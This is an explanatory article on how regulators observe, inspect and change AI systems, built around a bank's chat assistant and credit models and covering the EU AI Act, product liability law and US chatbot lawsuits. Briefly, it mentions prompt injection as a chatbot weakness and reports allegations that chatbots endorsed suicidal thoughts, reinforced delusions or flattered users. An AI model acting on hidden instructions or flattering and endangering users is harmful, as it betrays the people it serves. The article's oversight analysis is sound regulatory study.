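# How regulators observe, inspect and change AI systems

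## What it means to observe, inspect and modify an AI system

In overseeing artificial intelligence (AI), a public authority finds out what an AI system does, examines how its makers built it, and gets it changed when something is wrong. Each task corresponds to a property of the system. Observability is how well an outsider can follow the system's behavior and the industry around it over time. Inspectability is how far someone can examine the system's parts directly. Modifiability covers how far the system can be changed, who may change it, and what effect the changes have. How much of each property an authority can get depends on what the system consists of and who holds each part.

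### A bank's assistant and its parts

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant for questions about fees, blocked cards and mortgages. An AI company trained the language model behind the assistant, and the bank pays for access to it.

That company started from *training data*, a large collection of text, and an *architecture*, the plan for which calculations the model performs and in what order. The calculations use billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with the actual next piece, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights determine how the model behaves, although nobody wrote them by hand. All of this runs on *computing infrastructure* (chips, data centres and cloud services), which often belongs to yet another company.

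*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset. The AI company has already fine-tuned its model to hold conversations. The bank might fine-tune it again on a few thousand past exchanges between customers and staff, so that the replies use the bank's terms.

The *serving stack* is everything around the weights that helps answer a customer's question. Suppose a bank customer asks what an overdraft costs. The bank's software places a system prompt (standing instructions, such as never to recommend an investment) before her question, searches the bank's documents for the fee table and adds the relevant page. The model computes a reply from all of this text. A filter then screens the reply, and a log stores the exchange. If the answer is wrong, the fault may lie in the weights or in an outdated fee table.

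Under EU law, the AI company is the model's *provider*, because it developed the model and put it on the market under its own name. The bank is a *deployer*, because it uses an AI system in its own work. It will often be a provider too, since a bank that assembles the assistant and runs it under its own name is the provider of the system, while the AI company remains the provider of the model. If the bank fine-tunes the weights, it is also a *downstream modifier*, someone other than the original provider who changes a model. The *user* here is the customer, who sees only a chat window. An *outside auditor* may examine the assistant for the bank or for an authority. A *regulator* has legal powers, and this assistant has at least two regulators: the AI Office, which is the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and a national authority responsible for the bank's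 system.

### Three conditions in place of transparency

In *Observe, inspect, modify*, Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch (2023) proposed three conditions for governing generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in its training data): industrial observability, public inspectability and technical modifiability. Industrial observability concerns the industry as a whole, including how consumer applications depend on computing infrastructure. Public inspectability concerns the technical make-up of the underlying model, down to its files. Technical modifiability is the extent to which someone can change that model, for example so that its output carries a digital watermark.

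Ferrari's chapter in *Governing the Digital Society* (2025) renames the first condition "analytical observability" and extends it to the model's architecture, training data and training procedures. He pictures the field as a tree, with computing infrastructure at the bottom, models as the trunk and applications at the top. The bank's assistant is one of these applications, so a change to the underlying model affects it whether or not the bank asked for the change. The wider sense of observability is more useful to regulators, who have to follow both a market and the behaviour of particular systems within it.

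Ferrari objects that the word "transparency" leaves open which information an outsider should get, and which outsider should get it. An AI company could meet a duty to be "transparent" with a two-page summary of its training data or with the full weights. *Towards platform observability* (Rieder and Hofmann, 2020), which is about online platforms such as YouTube and Airbnb, makes a deeper argument. It argues that transparency "nominally describes a state that may exist or not", as though a regulator only had to open a black box, while observability draws attention to the conditions under which someone can keep observing.

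One criticism of calls for transparency is that they assume disclosure makes things visible, people understand what they see, and understanding leads to sound judgement. Any of these steps can fail. Organisations choose what to reveal and in what form, and some reveal certain things to hide others.

The technology also makes AI systems hard to inspect. In a spam filter that learns from users' labels, every word of an email slightly affects whether it is classed as spam, so an inspector with the entire program still cannot trace a rejected message to a single rule. Larger systems split the decision between models. On YouTube, for example, one model picks hundreds of candidate videos and another ranks them. These systems also keep changing as their users' behavior changes, which defeats what Rieder and Hofmann call the "snapshot logic" of audits.

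Rieder and Hofmann want continuous access, and they give examples. German petrol stations must report their prices in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, and the public can follow them on the web and in apps. Before the German parliamentary election of 2017, 4,500 volunteers joined a project that used browser plugins to record what Google showed them when they searched for parties and candidates. Rieder and Hofmann would still use reports and disclosures, but they reject the idea that disclosure is enough on its own.

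Their argument needs some adjustment to fit the bank. A platform's recommendations change whenever its users do, but the assistant's weights typically stay the same until somebody replaces them. An inspector can therefore examine a fixed file, at least in principle, so a snapshot of the weights is more useful than the platform cases suggest. A snapshot of the whole assistant can quickly go out of date, because the bank can rewrite the system prompt at any time.

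### Defining the thing to be regulated

An authority also has to decide what it is overseeing. Elizabeth Fisher's 2014 article on chemicals defined a *regulatory object* as whatever regulators understand to be the "thing" they regulate, and Ferrari takes the term from that article. For the bank's assistant, the object could be the AI company's model, the bank's fine-tuned version of it, or the complete service with its prompt and documents. Each choice involves different parties and different evidence.

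European regulators of genetically modified crops faced a comparable difficulty, since modified maize looks like any other maize, whether whole or milled into flour. Lezaun's *Creating a new object of government* describes how the EU took as its unit the "transformation event", the particular instance of genetic modification from which an organism descends. To make this unit usable, international rules also had to give every event one unambiguous name, and laboratories had to develop tests for the DNA fragments that mark it. Traders recorded the presence of modified material and passed this information on at every sale, leaving a continuous paper trail that officials could check against the goods.

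AI models have names too, but an equivalent of the DNA test is harder to supply. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model without leaving an inserted fragment to look for, and a bank that accesses its model over the internet has no model file to test.

High-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, raised the problem for software. In 2012 Peer Steinbrück, the Social Democrats' candidate for German chancellor, proposed that the supervisor judge every trading algorithm by its strategy, stress-test it, and approve it again after every change. Seyfert's *Codes, Strategien, Verhalten* shows why the eventual law took a different approach. Defining an algorithm by its code works badly because programmers often change the code without changing its function. Defining it by its strategy requires proof of intention, which firms guard and complex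 market interactions obscure. A strategy can even become manipulative without any change to the code, if the law changes.

The German High-Frequency Trading Act, in force since 15 May 2013, defines an algorithm by its effects in the exchange's order book, namely which security is bought or sold and in what quantity. The full sequence of automated steps behind such an order counts as one algorithm. Firms decide where to draw the internal boundaries and must label the result. The labelling duty has applied on the Frankfurt exchange since 1 April 2014, according to Deutsche Börse's *High-frequency trading*. Firms must also keep their trading data for five years so that supervisors can reconstruct events when something goes wrong.

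Nathan Coombs, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, studied how the labelling worked, and The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany’s Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016) summarises his findings. Firms had to report "material changes" to their algorithms, which could change every few weeks, and whether a firm reported a change depended on how it interpreted the phrase. The labels helped investigators look for manipulation but did not reveal it by themselves. Coombs also saw the culture change as compliance officers gained the standing to make traders explain their strategies, though the account of the freewheeling early days comes from an interview with one such officer.

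Ferrari cites Seyfert's work to support the view that regulators need a detailed account of an AI system's material properties before they can inspect or change it. The German case only partly supports this. Supervisors did need a definition, but they got a workable one by recording effects without examining the code. This made the systems observable, but supervisors gave up routine inspection. An authority that defined the bank's assistant by the answers customers receive would make the same trade-off, and would later find it hard to explain why an answer was wrong.

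### Why each condition needs the others

Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch argue that the three conditions depend on one another. AlgoSoc's *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), an edited version of their introduction, describes observing the industry as "futile without the ability to inspect and modify".

Suppose a bank's AI assistant quotes wrong overdraft fees, and does so more often to customers who make spelling mistakes. A supervisor with access to logs and complaints can see this pattern but not its cause. The document search may fail on misspelt words, the bank's fine-tuning data may have included very few such customers, or the AI company's model may have a weakness that also affects other banks. The bank can repair the search software but not the underlying model, so a supervisor who cannot inspect the system does not know which company to contact.

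An auditor who receives the weights and the fine-tuning data in March, and nothing afterwards, can find the gap in the data and report it. But if the AI company replaces the model in May and the bank rewrites its system prompt in June, his report will describe an assistant that customers no longer use. Even if nothing had changed, the report would not have led to any fees being corrected unless someone had the power to require it.

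An authority that could only give orders might tell the bank to block every reply that mentions a fee, which would stop the correct replies as well as the wrong ones. It would need to inspect the system to find and fix the cause, and observe it to learn whether the next update had undone the fix.

"Futile" is too strong, though. The German labels helped investigators who had no routine access to any code, and Italy did not need to understand ChatGPT's weights to ban it temporarily in early 2023 over privacy concerns. The same article's milder claim, that systems are observable, inspectable and modifiable to varying degrees, holds up better. The bank adds that when a system is low on one of these, an authority can do less with the others.

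Concern about existential risk is compatible with the framework, although Ferrari sets the framework against talk of such risk, which he thinks removes AI from democratic negotiation. An authority that fears a catastrophe has more reason than most to want the powers to observe, inspect and modify AI systems, and EU law places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because of "systemic risk".

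### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act bans some practices outright and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. An assistant that only explains fees would not normally count as high-risk, but one that assessed customers' creditworthiness would. The chapter on models covers the underlying general-purpose model in both cases. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The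 high-risk requirements were due to apply from the same day, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cooley reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has mainly given itself more time. Until December 2027, a credit-scoring system that the bank builds on its general-purpose model does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, although the AI Office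 can already enforce the Act's duties against the company that trained the model.

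## How far a trained model can be treated as ordinary software

A bank can decide on small loans with a rule that a programmer writes or with a model that it trains on its past loans. Both are software in the everyday sense, but software regulations rely on properties of conventional programs, only some of which a trained model has. Someone has written down what a conventional program should do, and a specialist can read its source code. An engineer can trace a fault to particular lines and repair it without disturbing the rest. The same input gives the same output, and testers can check the cases that matter.

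### One loan application, two programs

Suppose the hand-written rule looks like this:

```
if repayments <= 0.30 * income and missed_payments == 0:
    approve()
else:
    refuse()
```

A bank's loan program refuses any applicant whose repayments would exceed 30% of their income. One applicant earns €40,000 a year and has never missed a repayment, but the program refuses her because she would owe €13,000 a year, or 32.5% of her income. An inspector who reads the code can see this reason, and can also see that she would have got the loan at €12,000 a year and that her age and address played no part. He can compare the 30% limit with the bank's lending policy and ask who chose it.

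The code that runs a learned model is about as short:

```
risk = model.predict(applicant)
if risk < 0.10:
    approve()
else:
    refuse()
```

From the code, the inspector learns that the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is 10% or more and, with a little more reading, which data about the applicant the program passes to the model. The lending criteria are in a separate file of weights, not in the code.

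How much the inspector can learn from that file depends on its size. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, with only two inputs. Training on past loans has produced the sum z = −4.1 + 0.06 × (repayments as a percentage of income) + 0.9 × (missed payments), and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^−z). For this applicant z is −2.15 and the risk is 10.4%, so the bank refuses her again. The inspector can work out that, for people with no missed payments, refusals begin when repayments reach about 31.7% of income. The model is nearly as readable as the rule. But he cannot find a reason in the file why the weight on repayments is 0.06 and not 0.05, because nobody chose it. Training calculated it from the repayment records of earlier borrowers.

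Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that has 200 inputs and 100,000 weights. The source code above stays the same. But each weight now affects the scores of many applicants, and no single weight stands for debt, so the inspector cannot find the reason for a score by reading the file. He can still experiment, for instance by raising an applicant's income by €1,000 to see whether her predicted risk falls, but the result holds only for her and perhaps for people like her.

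Inspectors struggle to understand a trained model more because of the number of weights and how they interact than because the model learned them. Very large hand-written programs are also hard to follow.

Source code can be complete before any lending criteria exist. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe vendors who sell software that includes the code for training a model, but not the data or a trained model. The model learns its behaviour from the customer's own data. Engler and Renda recommended that the AI Act discourage this arrangement for high-risk uses.

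### The comparison, property by property

A general-purpose language model, like the one the bank's chat assistant uses, has its own column because it differs from the credit model almost as much as the credit model differs from the rule.

| Property | Hand-written loan rule | Large learned credit model | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Lending policy states the criteria | Developers state a goal, and training supplies the criteria | Developers describe desired conduct, with no full list of tasks |
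| Readable source code | Shows the criteria | Shows the inputs and the cut-off | Shows how text enters and leaves the model |
| Fault traceable to a line | Usually | Only outside the weights | Only outside the weights |
| Patch with local effect | Yes | Only outside the weights | Only outside the weights |
| Repeatable output | Yes | Yes, while the weights stay fixed | Often not |
| Tests of known cases | A handful can cover the rule | Past loans give an error rate | Tests sample an open-ended range of uses |

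A learned model can meet its stated goal and still do the wrong thing. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines how far experts can check an AI system against two checklists for public purchasing, one Canadian and one from the World Economic Forum. One of its examples is a healthcare algorithm that predicts patients' costs without bias. The code has no faults, but if a hospital uses predicted cost to measure how ill someone is, the algorithm can still disadvantage minority patients, because people with poorer access to care spend less on it. Lenders have a similar problem, since a bank's records show how approved borrowers repaid but not how refused applicants would have.

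Faults in the hand-written rule are usually easier to find. If a programmer types 0.03 for 0.30, the bank will refuse nearly everyone and a colleague will find the typo. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a video-game character speaks a line because a human programmed it to, whereas developers cannot say precisely why a generative model picks certain words over others. He also thought that research into the inner workings of models was finally on the right track, so this limit may not be permanent.

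Correcting a decision can have wider side effects in a trained model than in a written rule. If the bank raises the limit in its rule from 30% to 35%, the decision changes only for people between those two figures. In the two-input formula, the bank could lower the debt weight from 0.06 to 0.05. This would reduce the applicant's estimated risk to 7.8% and get her the loan, but it would also lower the estimate for everyone else with repayments. Someone whose repayments take 20% of income would go from 5.2% to 4.3%, which matters if the bank sets interest rates by risk. Retraining the large network could shift any score in either direction. Such side effects complicate orders to change a model.

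Shen and colleagues list ways to correct a deployed model without retraining it from scratch: fine-tuning, "unlearning" (removing the influence of particular training data) and placing examples in the model's input. In 2023 they judged that all of these needed more work, especially for systems with many interacting parts. More crudely, the bank can add a line to the surrounding code that approves anyone below 35% with no missed payments, whatever the model's estimate. This is an ordinary software patch, so it is as local as any other, but it doesn't fix the weakness in the model.

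Trained models are closer to ordinary software in repeatability than people often assume. A credit model with fixed weights gives the same application the same score each time. A chat assistant's answers vary because the software usually picks each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely. An operator can switch this randomness off, though tiny rounding differences between runs may still change an answer. An inspector can deal with most of this variation by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

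The credit model and the language model differ in how they can be tested. Wang and Barocas (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators built their tools for predictive AI, meaning models trained for one task, such as estimating the risk of loan default. Evaluators of such a model know what to measure and roughly what inputs it will receive, and a second evaluator with the same data can reproduce the result. Evaluators usually hold back some past cases from training and compare the model's predictions for those cases with what happened.

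None of this transfers well to a model with no particular task. Evaluators instead test general capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, but those scores only weakly predict how well the model will, say, explain overdraft fees. The bank's prompts and fine-tuning change the results again. On this property, the distinction that matters to a regulator is between the credit model and the chatbot, and a law that puts everything "learned" into one class will miss it because both models learned their behaviour.

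Formal verification is a partial solution. Engineers prove mathematically that a system has a given property for every possible input, and safety-critical industries use the method widely. The proof is simple for the two-input formula, because the debt weight is positive and so more debt can never lower the estimated risk. Certifying neural networks was still a research topic when Shen and colleagues wrote.

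### What carries over

Much of the ordinary software toolkit still works for a trained model. Its weights are stored in files, so engineers can archive and date each version and compute a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. Version control for an AI system has to cover the weights, the system prompt, the filter settings and the documents that the system searches, as well as the code, because a change to any of them can change an answer.

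Version control also reveals less about a model than about ordinary software. An inspector who compares two versions of the loan rule can see that 0.30 became 0.35, whereas in the network he would see that 100,000 numbers changed slightly. He can still learn when the bank changed the model and who authorized it, but he has to test the new version to learn how it behaves.

The serving stack is mostly conventional software. Its search function, user accounts and databases have source code that specialists can read, and developers fix flaws in them with ordinary security updates. A chatbot's tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in a document is different, because part of that weakness lies in the model's weights. Access logs record who queried the system or changed its settings, just as they do for other software.

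Automatic monitoring can be used on a trained model as on ordinary software, but someone has to specify in advance what counts as unusual. Shen and colleagues found that once someone has chosen a quantity to watch, it is fairly easy to set thresholds and flag unusual values. Watching many quantities at once, however, produces false alarms. It is also hard to know what to record. For example, if a group of borrowers nobody had considered complains of unfair treatment next year, a bank can check the complaint only if it kept the right data this year.

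### From "software" to "machine-based system"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software developed with any of the techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning, logic-based approaches and statistical methods. Read broadly, this definition could have covered even a hand-written loan rule. Engler and Renda pointed out that the proposal assumed a single provider who places a finished system on the market and is accountable for it.

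The final AI Act dropped both the word "software" and the list of techniques from its definition of an AI system. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, trace the new definition to a text that leading jurisdictions negotiated at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An AI system is now a "machine-based system" that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. Describing what a system does, rather than how it does it, should help the definition outlast any particular technique.

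The Act treats the two loan programs differently because of the word "infers". Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so the Act covers the neural network but not the hand-written rule.

The Commission approved draft guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, a few days after the definition began to apply. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed on 29 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*, the guidelines exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics (fixed rules of thumb) and simple prediction systems from the definition. They are not binding, and the Commission intends to update them, as SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* notes.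 Meyers and colleagues consider them less technology-neutral than the Act.

Lawyers disagree about whether plain statistical formulas such as logistic regression count as AI or as ordinary software. This matters to banks because many credit scores are formulas of this kind. The worked example suggests that an inspector would lose little if a two-input formula were not treated as AI, but the loss would be greater for a formula with hundreds of inputs.

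Software law still applies to AI under the new wording. Most AI systems consist largely of software, and the EU's rules on compensation for defective products explicitly count AI as software.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces defined a product as a movable object or electricity, and lawyers argued for decades over whether that included software. The new directive settles the dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and it treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also doesn't count information as such as a product, so it doesn't cover the content of an e-book.

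An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the maker was careless or find the faulty line of code. The law also allows presumptions that are well suited to opaque models. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that her account is likely.

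Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An AI company that replaces the model behind a product is therefore liable for defects in the new model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as its manufacturer.

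In most member states, a maker can defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts will have to decide how this defence applies to trained models, which may be hard because nobody knows how to read their weights.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. If the credit model wrongly refuses an applicant, or the chat assistant quotes a customer the wrong overdraft fee, that person cannot claim under the directive and has to rely on contract, consumer, data protection or discrimination law. The Commission had proposed separate liability rules for AI that would have made some fault-based claims easier, but withdrew them in 2025.

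### Product or service: the American cases

American courts are deciding the same question case by case. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

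The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way to report problems, and characters designed with human mannerisms. The judge also let the mother proceed against Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. If other courts accept that theory, it would also apply to the AI company behind a bank's assistant. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, treats the ruling as a sign that courts are applying to AI the focus on design they had developed for social media. However, it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the parties later settled.

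The judge's distinction fits some parts of the technology better than others. A missing age check is a gap in the software around the model, which an engineer can fix by adding the check. Human mannerisms come at least partly from training, and the model's weights produced the harmful sentences. Product law's exclusion of ideas and expressions developed around human-authored books, films and games. When the exclusion is applied to a chatbot, product law applies most clearly to the ordinary software and least clearly to the learned behaviour.

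Courts have differed on whether to treat social media as a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts a California court that called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" with a federal court that examined each feature of the platforms separately. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court in that case declined to extend product liability to social media.

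OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". In Florida the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

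Another federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue in April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he rejected an argument about a parallel case in state court, so the decision has little bearing on products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated actions. Trial court rulings do not bind other courts, so the question remains open.

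### Bills that would settle it

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would answer the question directly by classing chatbots as consumer products. Providers would be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). California's SB 243 and a New York law focus on companion chatbots, but A5607 also covers customer service bots. It applies to businesses that merely make a chatbot available, so a bank in New Jersey would be liable for its assistant along with the AI company. The bill cleared its first committee on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November. It still needs approval from both chambers and the governor.

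A5607 follows the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model text that consumer and privacy groups wrote for state legislators. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harms but would excuse companies that made reasonable efforts. It too was still in committee.

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state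 AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, the draft could displace A5607 even if New Jersey passes that bill.

### Adjust the old rules or write new ones?

Wang and Barocas describe two camps. One regards generative AI as a "normal technology" and would strengthen existing laws and agencies. The other thinks its scale and autonomy call for new laws and perhaps a dedicated agency.

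Existing law works well when it judges results. A court can decide whether a product injured someone without a specification or readable source code, and the EU's legal presumptions reduce the need to explain the model. Those who favor treating models as ordinary software can add that many of the plaintiffs' complaints, such as missing age checks, concern conventional software.

Treating a model as ordinary software works less well when a claimant has to propose a safer design. American design-defect law often asks whether one was feasible, and National Law Review doubts that this test suits output that no specific programming produced. That doubt seems right only for some claims. A filter or an age check is a feasible alternative that any software expert can describe. If the complaint is that training made a chatbot flatter its users, the alternative is a differently trained model, and usually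 only the company has the means to build one and show that it would have been safer. Liability also applies after the harm has happened. An authority that wants to approve a system beforehand has to test it, and general-purpose models differ from conventional programs most in how they can be tested.

That is a good argument for separate rules, but not for applying them to everything that learns. Such a category would include both the two-input credit formula and the largest language models, and would leave out hand-written rules that do serious damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used code that would have been easy to read, yet in the 2010s it claimed unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, largely by averaging their annual income across the year.

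Another weakness of regulating generative models as a class is that legislators rely on technical features all the models share, such as the amount of computing power used in training, because the models have so many uses. Wang and Barocas call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and would regulate uses and their effects. Meyers and colleagues, whose think tank received support from Amazon and Microsoft for the project, also expect computing power to become a poor guide to risk as smaller models improve.

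If regulators governed only the uses of AI, a bank would be responsible for faults in an underlying model that it cannot repair. Engler and Renda warned in 2022 against high-risk systems built on models that the systems' providers can reach only over the internet and can neither fully observe nor control. Some duties therefore have to fall on the company that trains the model. They have to cover how it tests the weights and what it does before replacing them, which software rules handle badly. These duties do not require a separate AI statute. Medical-device regulators have kept their existing law and added plans, approved in advance, for how a learned model may change.

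## Which layers of a system can be seen, and by whom

No single company holds every part of the bank's assistant, and outsiders can see some parts much more easily than others. Ferrari's chapter in *Governing the Digital Society* divides the underlying model into five layers that an inspector could examine, but it leaves out most of the serving stack because it covers only the model. The first five rows of the table below are Ferrari's layers, and the other five cover material that matters in the assistants of 2026.

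| Layer | Form | How an inspector examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images or video | Searches it and reads samples |
| Fine-tuning data | Text, dialogues, labels | Reads examples and checks which cases they cover |
| Architecture | Configuration file | Reads the number, size and order of the model's parts |
| Trained weights | Weights file | Loads the file, runs the model and measures what happens inside |
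| Scripts for training and output | Computer code | Reads the code or runs it again |
| System prompt | Text | Reads it and compares versions |
| Filters | Rules, or small models with cut-offs | Reads the settings and sends test messages |
| Reasoning traces | Text that the model writes before its answer | Compares the trace with the answer |
| Tool permissions | Settings and access keys | Checks what the model may read, change or send |
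| Internal test results | Scores, reports, transcripts | Checks the method and repeats some tests |

For each of the first five layers, Ferrari also lists a *model card*, a document in which the developer describes the model, as an alternative to examining the layer directly. A configuration file is a page or two of settings, so a good description can replace it. A description of the training data is a much poorer substitute, because an inspector cannot search the description for a particular website or group of people. Ferrari warns that model cards can offer "superficial transparency", and reports that researchers and politicians criticised early cards from OpenAI and Meta for lacking detail.

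Companies that publish their weights usually publish the architecture too, but they are often less open about data. Meta, for example, pointed to the datasets behind its LLaMA model but left out details of how it had selected and processed them. Companies that keep their weights private sometimes still disclose information about their data. Google named the databases it used to fine-tune its PaLM model for medicine, including more than 200,000 sets of questions and answers.

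The added layers can matter as much as the weights. Suppose two banks' assistants use the same model and differ only in that one has permission to block cards. The same misunderstanding could leave a customer without money at that bank but produce only a wrong sentence at the other. Some of the evidence is also short-lived, since the complete text that the software assembles for an answer often disappears unless someone has arranged to log it.

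### Black box, grey box, white box and outside the box

*Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. The bank's customers have this access, so they see replies affected by the system prompt and the filters but can't see the prompt or the filters themselves.

*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or some of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. If the assistant answers that an overdraft costs €15, the probabilities might show that "€5" was almost as likely. A reasoning trace also counts as internal information if the company hides it from users; otherwise it is ordinary output.

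*White-box access* is full access to the weights, activations and architecture. *Outside-the-box access* covers the material around the model: training and fine-tuning data, scripts, internal test results and conversations with staff. System prompts, filter settings and tool permissions also fit best here, since they are separate from the weights. White-box access does not include all of this. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it but may know almost nothing about its training data. An auditor can also read a company's test reports without having access to the weights.

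Researchers define grey-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for access to logs, system prompts, document stores and records of tool use, without the weights or the training data, which it counts as part of white-box access. By that definition, the bank has grey-box access to its own assistant, even if the AI company never shows it any probabilities. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns grey-box access to trusted outside auditors, who might review a company's documentation and test methods.

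The papers also disagree about how much access regulators have, largely because they consider regulators at different times. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an external regulator black-box access, while Vadlamani and colleagues give regulators grey-box or white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator arrives afterwards and has only the harmful outputs until the companies cooperate. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access regulators typically have when they check compliance. One authority could be in both positions during the same case, so a contract or law that promises "grey-box access" should list the files and data it means.

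### What the AI Act makes model providers write down

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Only the training data summary has to be public. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to keep all four complete and consistent.

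Providers must give the technical documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists its minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the design of the model and its training process. Providers must also explain their main design choices and report how they tested the model and what they found. For models with systemic risk, they must describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing in more detail.

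A bank that builds its assistant on the model gets a shorter list of information under Annex XII. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection and AI, reproduces the list, which covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Annex XII does not require test results or the reasons behind design choices. If the assistant handles misspelt questions badly, the bank may therefore not learn whether the AI company already knew of the weakness. The bank could argue that it should be told, because Article 53 requires the information to let system providers understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the same provision protects trade secrets.

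Both annexes require the provider to include descriptions, but not the weights file or the dataset, so in Ferrari's terms they are detailed model cards. An authority that wants the files has to use its compulsory powers.

Providers of free and open-source models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from both sets of documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they must still publish the training-data summary. This limit to the exemption is sensible because nobody can recover a list of sources from the weights.

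### The public summary of training data

The duty to publish a summary of training content began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its form a "common minimal baseline". The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly. It will not check whether the provider used a particular book or article, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

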